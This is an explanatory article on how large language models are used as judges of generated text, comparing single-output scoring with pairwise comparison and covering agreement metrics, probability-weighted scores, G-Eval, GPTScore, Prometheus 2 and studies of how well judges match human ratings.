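# Scoring One Text or Comparing Two: How Language Models Judge Generated Text

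## What an LLM judge is and the two ways to ask it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses text, usually text that another model wrote. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, check summaries, grade essays and hold back poor replies before users see them. The model needs no special training. A written instruction, called the prompt, specifies what to assess and what form the answer should take, usually either a score for one text or a choice between two.

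Suppose a user asks two chatbots to explain in one sentence why ice floats. Chatbot A replies, "Ice floats because it is less dense than water." Chatbot B replies, "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it and floats." A developer asks the judge to score each reply from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt, and both get a 4. The developer then puts both replies into one prompt and asks which is better, and the judge picks B. These results are consistent because both replies are correct and earn a good mark, but B's also explains why ice is less dense.

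### What judges replaced

Before LLM judges, a developer who wanted to know whether a chatbot's replies were good mostly had to ask people. Human ratings are still the standard that researchers check LLM judges against. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that popularised the name "LLM-as-a-judge", calls these ratings "exceptionally slow and costly".

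BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, were inexpensive alternatives that measure how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a reference answer. They work poorly on open-ended requests because many good answers share few words with any one reference. In *BALSAM*, a benchmark of Arabic tasks (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer to one question was the single word "Paris". One model replied with that word, others replied correctly in 25 words or more, and the short reply scored higher. The model that gave it ranked first overall on BLEU and ROUGE, but human raters ranked it eighteenth of 22.

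Across the benchmark's categories, the average correlation with human ratings (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none) was 0.11 for ROUGE, 0.13 for BLEU, and 0.18 for BERTScore, which compares meanings rather than exact words. An LLM judge reached 0.92, but only after a model had cut each long reply down to just its answer. With the same step, ROUGE rose only to 0.33.

Word overlap works better when good answers look alike. In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law exams, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between BLEU and human grades on 45 solutions. German law exam answers follow a fixed structure and cite the same statutes, so a strong answer repeats much of the reference.

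Researchers also built metrics by training models on human ratings, such as COMET for translation. These metrics need labelled examples for each kind of task and tend to be less accurate on other kinds. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (2025) cites a comparison in which judges trained this way did very well on the kinds of task they were trained for but often did worse than GPT-4, a general model, on others.

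### The two formats

In single-output scoring, the judge receives one text and gives it a score or label, such as a number from 1 to 5 or "pass" or "fail". Papers also call this pointwise, absolute or direct assessment, and Zheng and colleagues call it single answer grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts that answer the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. Some papers call this pairwise ranking or relative preferences. In the listwise format, the judge ranks a whole set of texts at once.

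A few set-ups combine the two methods. Wolfe's *Using LLMs for Evaluation* describes how the team behind the chatbot Vicuna showed GPT-4 two answers together and asked for a separate score for each, with the higher score deciding the winner. GPT-4 scored each answer separately, but it could see the other answer when it did so.

Two single scores always imply a preference or a tie, but that preference may differ from the judge's choice when it sees both texts together. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), warns that a judge may give one text a 5 and another a 4, and still not pick the 5 in a direct comparison. The result of a single comparison can't be converted into scores, because knowing that B won doesn't establish what score B deserves.

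Comparing texts also takes more judgments than scoring them. Ten chatbots' answers to one request need ten scores, but comparing every pair takes 45 judgments, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Some questions also don't call for a comparison. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, Yan gives the example of faithfulness, because a reply either sticks to its source document or does not, and knowing that it is more faithful than another reply does not show whether it is faithful. For subjective qualities such as tone or persuasiveness, Yan considers comparison more reliable.

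### References and rubrics are a separate choice

A developer can also give the judge a reference answer, a known good answer to compare against. Zheng and colleagues list "reference-guided grading" beside scoring and comparison, and add that developers can combine the three. Li and colleagues treat the reference as an optional input to any format. A developer can also add a rubric to any format. A rubric is a written description of what earns each score or a list of points that a text must meet.

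Existing studies cover most of the combinations. Nagl and colleagues score single outputs using both a rubric and a reference. Their judge gets the exam task, an expert's solution and one candidate solution, and scores the candidate on ten dimensions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) does much the same for students' mathematics. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, give the judge a five-level rubric but no reference summary. Wolfe describes an early test in which GPT-4 had to choose which of two answers was closer to a known good reference answer.

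If a study finds that scoring with a rubric beats comparison without one, the advantage could come from the rubric, the format, or both.

### How studies measure a judge

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same verdict. If they agree on 8 of 10 replies, agreement is 80%. But two raters who give verdicts without reading the replies will also agree fairly often.

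Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If the judge and the person each pass five of ten replies, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for two passes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for two fails, or 0.5. If they agree on eight replies, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If each instead passes eight of the ten and they again agree on eight, the percentage agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement rises to 0.68 and kappa falls to about 0.38.

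Percentage agreement can be much higher than kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on the human comparisons that Zheng and colleagues had collected. The highest kappa was 0.511, from a judge that agreed with people 84.9% of the time. Correcting for chance probably explains only part of this gap. With two possible verdicts, each given half the time, the correction would lower 0.849 to about 0.70. The percentage also leaves out every pair that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

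*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out that kappa also has a weakness. It can be very low when one label dominates, even if the raters agree on most items. Suppose a judge and a person each flag two of 100 replies as unsafe, with no overlap. They agree on 96 replies, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Whether that score is fair depends on what the flags are for. Someone who wants to catch unsafe replies would say it is, because the judge missed both of the replies the person flagged.

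Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, which is why *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers it. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, and it can treat a three-point difference as worse than a one-point difference. Suppose a person gives four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and the judge gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The two scores for each text differ by 3, so the observed disagreement, measured as a squared difference, is 9. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference between any two of the eight scores, which is 8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 9/8 = −0.125, which is worse than chance.

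Haldar and colleagues got negative alphas, −0.419 and −0.106, when they compared two models' fluency scores for news summaries with expert ratings. They suspect that their rubric contributed, because it required summaries to have no formatting problems and every summary was in lower case. A judge that marks every summary down for the same flaw would produce this kind of result.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the texts, not their scores. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of texts the two rankings put in the same order. If a person ranks four texts A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, about 0.67. Spearman's rho is based on how far apart each text's two ranks are, and it is 0.8 for the same rankings. Both run from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Many studies also report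 Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line. None of these three measures changes if the judge adds three points to every score, so the judge above that gave 4, 5, 6 and 7 has a correlation of 1 on all three, even though its alpha is below zero.

All of these figures depend on whose ratings the judge's scores are compared with. SummEval, the set of 1,600 news summaries that Haldar and colleagues used, includes ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with each panel's ratings and found correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 for the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 for the crowd workers.

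Experts also disagree with each other. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams on a scale of 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, pairs of experts reached a mean kappa of only 0.43 with each other, so a judge with a kappa of 0.5 on that material is doing about as well as can be expected.

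### Ordering and placement

Suppose careful human graders score ten essays from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. They give the essays 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, so five pass and five fail. A judge gives the same essays, in the same order, 55, 60, 65 and so on up to 100. It ranks all ten correctly, so its rank correlation with the graders is 1. But it also passes every essay, so it agrees with the graders on only half of the pass-or-fail decisions. This is the level of agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

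The judge's ordering is perfect because it ranks the texts correctly from worse to better. Its placement is bad because its scores sit at the wrong level of the scale, so the pass mark no longer means what it should. A school could use this judge as it is to choose the best of the ten essays, but not to decide who passes.

Real judges show the same split. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' scores had similar correlations with human scores, all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on the same essays. At least one of them must be wrong, but correlation does not reveal this. When a pass mark was applied, the share of false fails was 56% in the worst case, and it dropped to 10% after Sunkavalli recalibrated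 the scores using essays with known human marks.

A constant offset like this is the easiest fault to correct. In *MA-Bench*, two alternative judges were more lenient than the main one by a roughly constant amount but ranked the models in nearly the same order, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Other judges exaggerate the differences between scores. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on the readability of program code before and after a clean-up. The two ranked the versions similarly (0.77), but the improvement in the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large as in the human's.

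Judges can also use only a narrow part of the scale, which makes responses harder to rank. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), better responses often scored above 8 out of 10 and worse ones only slightly lower, so many pairs tied. But a judge's scores can match human scores on average. In *BenGER*, the main judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average on a 100-point scale, although its score for a typical solution was about 11 points off.

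In pairwise comparison, the judge only picks the better of two texts, so it can't misplace either one on a rating scale. But its choice doesn't show how good either text is. When it picks B over A, both may be excellent or both may be useless.

This partly explains why researchers disagree about which format is better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparison agrees better with people, because each text gives the judge something to measure the other against. It also cites evidence that comparison is more easily swayed by length and tone, and that single scores are easier to fool with text designed to trick the judge. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, favor single scores. When they added features that appeal to a judge without making an answer better, preferences flipped in about 35% of comparisons,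 compared with 9% for single scores. But a format can agree well with people about ordinary answers and still be fooled by a bad answer with appealing features, or the reverse. Neither test checks whether an answer scored 4 out of 5 has the quality that score is supposed to represent.

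## How a prompt yields a score or a preference

Most of a judge prompt can stay the same in both formats. The table gives one prompt of each kind for the question about why ice floats.

| Part | Single-output scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are marking an answer to a school science question. | You are comparing two answers to a school science question. |
| Criterion | Consider only how well the answer explains why ice floats. | Consider only how well each answer explains why ice floats. |
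| Texts | The question, then one answer | The question, then Answer A and Answer B |
| Scale or options | 1: wrong. 2: mostly wrong. 3: partly right. 4: right, but could explain more. 5: right and complete. | A: Answer A is better. B: Answer B is better. T: they are equally good. |
| Reasoning | First write a sentence on what the answer explains and what it leaves out. | First write a sentence on how the two explanations differ. |
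| Output format | End with "Score:" and a whole number. | End with "Verdict:" and one letter. |

If two prompts differ in their rubric or other instructions, researchers can mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of the format. In their pairwise template, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Their single-score template has no warning about length, although length could sway a single score too. Tripathi and colleagues used two prompts that are more similar. Both tell the judge to check only whether a response follows formatting instructions, and both include the warning about length.

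The criterion can be broad or narrow. Zheng and colleagues use a broad one. They list several qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and level of detail, and leave the judge model to weigh them. A broad criterion suits a general ranking of chatbots, but it can include qualities that matter little for a particular question, such as creativity in an explanation of why ice floats.

The prompt also needs labels that mark where each text starts and ends, which is harder with conversations. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn conversation across two prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier reply. It did much better when they put both complete conversations into one prompt and told it to focus on the second question.

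Their single-score template has the judge give a number from 1 to 10 but doesn't define the numbers. The template in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) describes all five of its scores, from 0 for an answer unrelated to the reference answer to 4 for one that matches it completely. In experiments with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge needs both a reference answer and score descriptions to agree well with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that changing the scale alone can shift the results.

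The reasoning instruction comes before the output format because a model writes its reply in order, so an explanation can influence the score only if the model writes it first. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning before judging on ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders, and counted how often GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the default template, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before judging, failures fell to 6, but it often repeated a mistake from the answers it was judging. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt and the researchers then supplied its solution as a reference answer.

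Twenty judgments are a small test, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the separate prompt has a clear advantage, because the answers under review can't mislead a judge that hasn't seen them yet. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* found that reasoning adds little once the prompt includes detailed criteria.

### Reading a score

The simplest way to extract a score from the judge's reply is to have a program look for the printed number. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, take the last whole number in the reply. If the reply doesn't end with a number from 1 to 10, their program tries again, up to three times. Their prompt also tells the judge to write nothing after the number. This helps because the program would extract 10 from "8/10".

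The printed score leaves out the probabilities that the model calculated for the other scores. A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or digits. Before it writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. At the point where the score belongs, a program can read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" and use them to calculate the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability.

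Suppose the judge assigns these probabilities to the two chatbots' replies about ice:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Reply B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The expected scores are:

A: (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.20) + (4 × 0.45) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.65

B: (1 × 0) + (2 × 0.05) + (3 × 0.15) + (4 × 0.60) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.95

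If the judge prints its most likely score, both replies get a 4. B has the higher expected score, and the judge also chose B when it compared the two directly.

The five probabilities rarely add up to exactly 1, because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, so a program should divide each one by their total. If the five probabilities for reply A added up to only 0.9 and the program skipped this step, A's expected score would be about 3.29 instead of 3.65.

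The same method works for labels. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which tests ways of checking a model's reasoning, adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". If the "yes" tokens add up to 0.54 and the "no" tokens to 0.36, the result is 0.60. The model would print the same "yes" for 0.60 as for 0.99, so the printed label would be much less useful for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct.

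*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o score responses on a long scale, from 0 to 100, and averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. In its example, a judge that gives 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40 produces a final score of 34. Some models write a number such as 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0", so a program that reads only the first token would read 10 as 1.

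An expected score is a single number, so it doesn't show how the judge's probabilities are spread across the possible scores. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both produce an expected score of 3. A developer deciding which texts need a human check would also have to look at the spread.

### G-Eval

In 2023, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues) made expected scores widely known through a method for judging summaries and chatbot replies. The method combines expected scores with instructions that the judge model generates for itself. The paper's main example is a prompt that scores news summaries for coherence.

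The developer first writes a short description of the task and a criterion. One such criterion is coherence, scored from 1 to 5. Under its definition, a summary should build from sentence to sentence into a body of information about its topic, not just list related facts.

The developer then adds the heading "Evaluation Steps" and lets the model continue. In the coherence example, the model wrote three steps: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The paper calls this a chain of thought, though the term usually means a model's reasoning about a specific case. Here the model writes the steps from only the task description and the criterion, before it sees a summary, so they are more like a marking guide that the developer can reuse for every summary.

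The full prompt contains the description, the criterion, the steps, the article and one summary. It ends with a form that has a blank after "Coherence:" and a note to give scores only, so the next token the model generates should be the score.

Finally, a program calculates the expected score from the token probabilities. In the paper's illustration, a summary of a story about two football figures gets 2.59.

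Liu, Iter and colleagues gave two reasons for not using the printed score. On some tasks, a judge gave nearly every text the same number, such as a 3 out of 5. Judges also usually printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many texts with the same score.

On SummEval, the news summaries described earlier, G-Eval with GPT-4 as the judge had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. The correlation fell to 0.502 with printed scores and to 0.500 without the evaluation steps. Asking for a score from 1 to 5, with no detailed criterion or steps, still gave a correlation of 0.479. Most of the agreement therefore came from GPT-4 itself, and G-Eval's additions made a modest difference.

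The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4, raising GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. Users could not access GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 replies per summary. That rougher estimate may have reduced GPT-4's gain, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Kendall's tau gave the opposite result for GPT-4, falling from 0.446 without weighting to 0.418 with it. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute this to ties. Printed scores produce many tied pairs, which count as neither agreement nor disagreement. Expected scores separate those pairs, so the judge has more chances to order a pair wrongly. A developer who needs a complete ranking has to break those ties anyway, so the higher tau is not a good reason to prefer printed scores.

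### The mean or the most likely score

Later studies mostly favour the expected score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* showed that using a judge's whole distribution can give better results than taking its single most likely answer. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that expected scores did better than the most likely score in most of their runs across 30 combinations of dataset and model. Their judges had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the result may not fully apply to the largest models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* also found that averaging several sampled scores did better than taking the single most likely one.

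Expected scores mainly improve the ordering of texts, by separating those that would otherwise tie. They do little to correct where texts fall on the scale. If a judge is too lenient, its expected scores will usually be too high as well. A developer who switches from printed to expected scores has to set the pass mark again. With a pass mark of 4, both replies about ice pass on their printed scores but fail on their expected scores of 3.65 and 3.95. An expected score also can't reach 5 unless the judge gives all the probability to 5.

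Reasoning written before the score can narrow the probability distribution over scores. Suppose the judge first writes, "The answer is correct but does not explain why ice is less dense, so it deserves a 4." Nearly all the probability will then be on the token "4", so the expected score will be close to 4.0 and will add almost nothing to the written score. On another run the judge might have written a harsher sentence and given a 3, but the probabilities from the first run don't show this.

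Because such choices change the scores, Liu, James and colleagues recommend that studies report the score range and how they extracted the score, including whether they calculated any expected scores from token probabilities or printed numbers. Without those details, two papers that use the same model and texts may be reporting different measurements.

### Reading a preference

In pairwise comparison, the model answers with a label instead of a number, usually A, B or tie. If the prompt doesn't offer a tie, the model has to choose even when the texts are equally good, and its choice may then depend on something irrelevant, such as which text came first.

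Some prompts also have the judge say how large the difference is. *PopAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to match human preferences, gives the judge five options, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". The judge must write its own answer to the request before it compares the two given answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* includes a prompt in which the judge sees both texts and rates each from 1 to 9.

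A program can read a preference from the printed label or from the label probabilities. With five options, it can assign values from +2 for "A is much better" to −2 for "B is much better" and calculate an expected preference. Suppose the probabilities, in that order, are 0.05, 0.35, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The most likely label is a tie, but the expected preference is 0.10 + 0.35 + 0 − 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.20, a slight lean towards A.

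Many judges have position bias, so developers often ask for each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts. The text labeled A in the first prompt is labeled B in the second, so the program has to match the labels to the texts before it combines the results. Tripathi and colleagues record the model's values for the A, B and tie tokens in both orders and combine them into one preference.

Suppose a judge whose prompt has no tie option gives reply B a 0.70 probability of winning when B comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, so B wins narrowly. Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a text wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts count as a tie. Here the judge is more likely to choose B in the first order and A in the second, so the result is a tie.

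The strict rule can record a tie when the average clearly favours B, and a win when the average barely does:

| Probability that B wins when first | Probability that B wins when second | Average | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Tie |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.74 | Tie |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | B wins |

In the second row, the judge strongly prefers B in one order and is almost undecided in the other, yet the strict rule records a tie. In the third row, the judge barely prefers B, but does so in both orders, so B wins. The strict rule guards against wins that depend on position, but it records a tie both when the judge rates the two texts as equal and when its verdict changes with the order.

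These results assume that the program takes the more likely verdict each time. If the model instead draws its verdict at random according to the probabilities, the strict rule can give different results on different runs. In the first row, B would win both orders with probability 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, and A would win both with probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The probability of a tie would be the remaining 0.54.

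Averaging the probabilities before picking a winner keeps information that the strict rule discards. The first two rows of the table are both ties under the strict rule, but their averages are 0.55 and 0.74, so the judge prefers B much more strongly in the second.

Zheng and colleagues also describe an alternative that takes less computation, putting the texts in a random order and asking only once. Position may decide any single verdict, but over many comparisons it should favour each system about equally often. This works for ranking chatbots on thousands of requests, but it is a poor choice when the verdict on one particular pair matters.

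Another approach is to give points for each verdict. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about a public website where people vote for the better of two chatbots, describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each chatbot's answers to 350 requests with those of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, which made 700 comparisons per chatbot. A win earned 10 points, a tie 5 and a loss 0, and a significant win or loss counted three times.

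Under this system, an ordinary win in one order and an ordinary loss in the other average 5 points, the same as a tie. But a significant win and an ordinary loss average (10 + 10 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 7.5, whereas they would count as a tie under the strict rule. Developers can also convert verdicts into win rates or fit a Bradley–Terry model to them.

### When a model hides its probabilities or reasons first

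Expected scores are easy to calculate when a developer runs the model directly, but commercial services often limit access to the token probabilities needed. *Auditing the Judge* used a service that returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. That is enough for a yes-or-no verdict or a scale from 1 to 5, but not for all 101 scores from 0 to 100. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of one analysis partly because they had no access to the underlying token values.

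*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) notes that most leading reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, don't provide token probabilities. Even if they did, probabilities read straight after the prompt might not match the models' final answers, because the reasoning in between determines those answers.

The usual solution is to ask the model the same question several times and average the scores. Each run includes its own reasoning, so the average reflects differences in reasoning as well as uncertainty about the final number. If five of eight runs give a reply 4 and three give it 3, the estimated expected score is 3.625. For pairwise comparison, a program can count how often each text wins in each order. If B wins six of eight runs when it comes first and three of eight when it comes second, its estimated probabilities of winning are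 0.75 and 0.375, which average about 0.56.

Developers usually run these repeats at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens. At 1, the model draws each token according to its calculated probability, and at 0 it is supposed to pick the most likely token every time. G-Eval sampled 20 replies from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, and *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* used the same number and setting two years later.

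An average of 20 samples is still only a rough estimate. For reply A about ice, it would typically differ from the true expected score by about 0.2, and the gap between A and B is only 0.3. With 64 samples, the typical error drops to about 0.1. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tests judges on research-level mathematics, averaged 64 calls for each answer when it compared how different prompts ranked the answers.

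Averaging even a few sampled scores can help. Lail and Markham tested GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each request comes with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge scores each response separately and succeeds only if the correct one scores higher than all three others. It succeeded on 71.7% of requests with one score per response and on 81.5% with the average of eight. Three samples gave about 70% of that gain. Eight samples cost only five times as much as one because the service charged for the prompt once.

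The test counts ties as failures, so much of this improvement may come from breaking them. Ties for the highest score fell from 20.4% of requests to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, and a coin toss had decided it, the success rates would have been about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. Lail and Markham also turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so their results don't show how much averaging would help a judge that reasons at length.

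Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores fully repeatable. Averaging eight runs at that setting raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which could not happen if every run gave the same scores. Lail and Markham suspect the cause is tiny rounding differences in the hardware's calculations.

Repeated sampling only helps if the answers vary. When *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rate how likely various conclusions were, its rating for each item barely changed between samples, so averaging them would add little information. Scores that cluster at the top of the scale cause a similar problem. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two Qwen models gave most of the mathematical solutions scores near 10, and more samples from such a judge would do little to separate good solutions from bad ones.

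## How one model is set many evaluation tasks

An LLM judge takes its criterion from the prompt, so a developer can have it judge a translation's politeness instead of its accuracy by rewriting a sentence. A trained metric such as COMET learns its criterion from human ratings, so it measures whatever the raters cared about. To make the same change, the developer would have to collect new ratings and train the metric again.

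One model can be set many evaluation tasks because developers train general models to follow many kinds of written instructions, and "assess whether this reply is polite" is one more instruction. The training text also contains words such as "polite" and "coherent" in many contexts, so the model can draw on those uses when it is given only a short definition.

When a model is given a new evaluation task through a prompt, nobody knows how well it judges until someone collects human ratings for that task. The developer of a trained metric already has human ratings and can set some aside to check the metric's accuracy.

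### Which lines of the prompt change

The table shows one judge with three tasks. Three lines of the prompt change and three stay the same.

| Line | Faithfulness of a summary | Politeness of a reply | Correctness against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (same) | Assess the text below on the stated criterion only. | Same | Same |
| Criterion (changes) | The article must support every statement in the summary. | The reply should treat the customer with respect, even when it refuses a request. | The answer must agree with the reference answer. Ignore differences in wording. |
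| Texts (changes) | The article, then the summary | The customer's message, then the reply | The question, the reference answer, then the answer |
| Labels (changes) | Faithful, unfaithful | 1 (rude) to 5 (very polite) | Correct, incorrect |
| Reasoning (same) | First give your reason in one sentence. | Same | Same |
| Output format (same) | End with "Verdict:" and one label. | Same | Same |

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used a template like this to write prompts for text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The template has seven parts. The role and the instruction to reason step by step are the same for every study, while the topic, data description, categories, classification rules and label wording change.

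A model can also write the parts that change. *AutoMetrics* (2025) has a model read a task description, a metric's name and some good and bad outputs, then describe what each score from 1 to 5 means. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a tool that lets a user explain in ordinary language how the scoring should change. A model then rewrites the task description, and the tool scores every record again. The new scores measure something slightly different from the old ones, so a rise in the average doesn't mean that the texts got better.

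### From GPTScore to general models

*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this idea, gave a model an instruction to write a good text and calculated how likely the model would be to produce the text under review, rather than asking it for a verdict. For the fluency of a summary, the instruction was "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text". A developer can measure another quality by changing the adjectives.

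The score adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

score = w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + wₘ log pₘ

Here p₁ is the probability of the text's first token given the instruction and the source, p₂ is the probability of the second token given those and the first token, and so on. The weights w are all equal. Suppose one summary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and another has three with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. With weights of 1 and natural logarithms, their scores are about −2.3 and −4.6, so the first summary is rated higher.

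Fu and colleagues tried this with 19 models on 37 datasets and 22 criteria, from fluency to whether a chatbot has a likeable personality. Scores were more reliable when the prompt defined the task and the criterion, and a few worked examples helped further. But a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback usually did worse than an earlier version.

Probability is an indirect measure of quality. A stock phrase is more probable than a fresh one that is just as good, and a false statement can be highly probable if people often make it. Later the same year, G-Eval instead had the model give a score and used the probabilities of the score tokens.

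Strong judges in 2023 and 2024 were mostly commercial models such as GPT-4. Smaller open models often failed even to give their verdict in the required form, and those trained as judges could usually either score one text or compare two, but not both. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built an open judge that could do both, using a criterion that the user writes.

They started from 100,000 scored responses covering 1,000 criteria. Each request had five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, which gave ten possible pairs. The better response in each pair was the one with the higher score, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation of how the two differed. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the scores and another on the pairs, then merged the copies. The simplest kind of merge is a weighted average of the models' internal numbers:

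merged model = α × scoring model + (1 − α) × comparison model

The final version used a more elaborate variant and did better than a model trained on both kinds of data together or models trained on one kind alone. On one benchmark, the larger Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human scores, compared with 0.420 for an ordinary Mixtral model of the same size and 0.679 for GPT-4.

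Today's general models can score one text or compare two when prompted, without this special training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate students use the same written criteria to sort answers to a test of little-known facts into three categories. The model's labels matched the students' on 90% to 93% of answers, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88.

### How well one judge does many tasks

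A developer can describe almost any evaluation task in a prompt, but the model may not do the task well. The output gives little indication of how well it did, because a judge can give a "4" with no sign of uncertainty even on a task it can't do.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. The tasks included assessing summaries, conversations, recipes, chains of reasoning and grammar. When the original human raters' instructions were available, the researchers used them as the prompt, adding only a list of permitted answers and a request not to explain the answer.

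The table gives some of GPT-4o's results. The last column estimates how well a single human rater agrees with the raters' combined verdict.

| What the judge assessed | Measure | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Conversations (Persona Chat, graded) | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.61 |
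| Conversations (Topical Chat, labelled) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o matched the combined ratings of recipes more closely than a single rater typically did. This doesn't show that it judges recipes better than people do, because one rater's scores contain a lot of noise. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when raters disagree, combining their labels can make a judge appear to match or surpass people.

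Safety was among the worst areas. Some models refused to answer or wrote an explanation instead of a label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced these replies with random labels. Random labels pull agreement towards zero but don't explain results below zero, and on DICES-990 the six models that most reliably gave valid answers all had a negative kappa. The human raters agreed poorly with each other on that dataset, so the criterion may have been unclear. All the models were also weak at judging whether a text was engaging.

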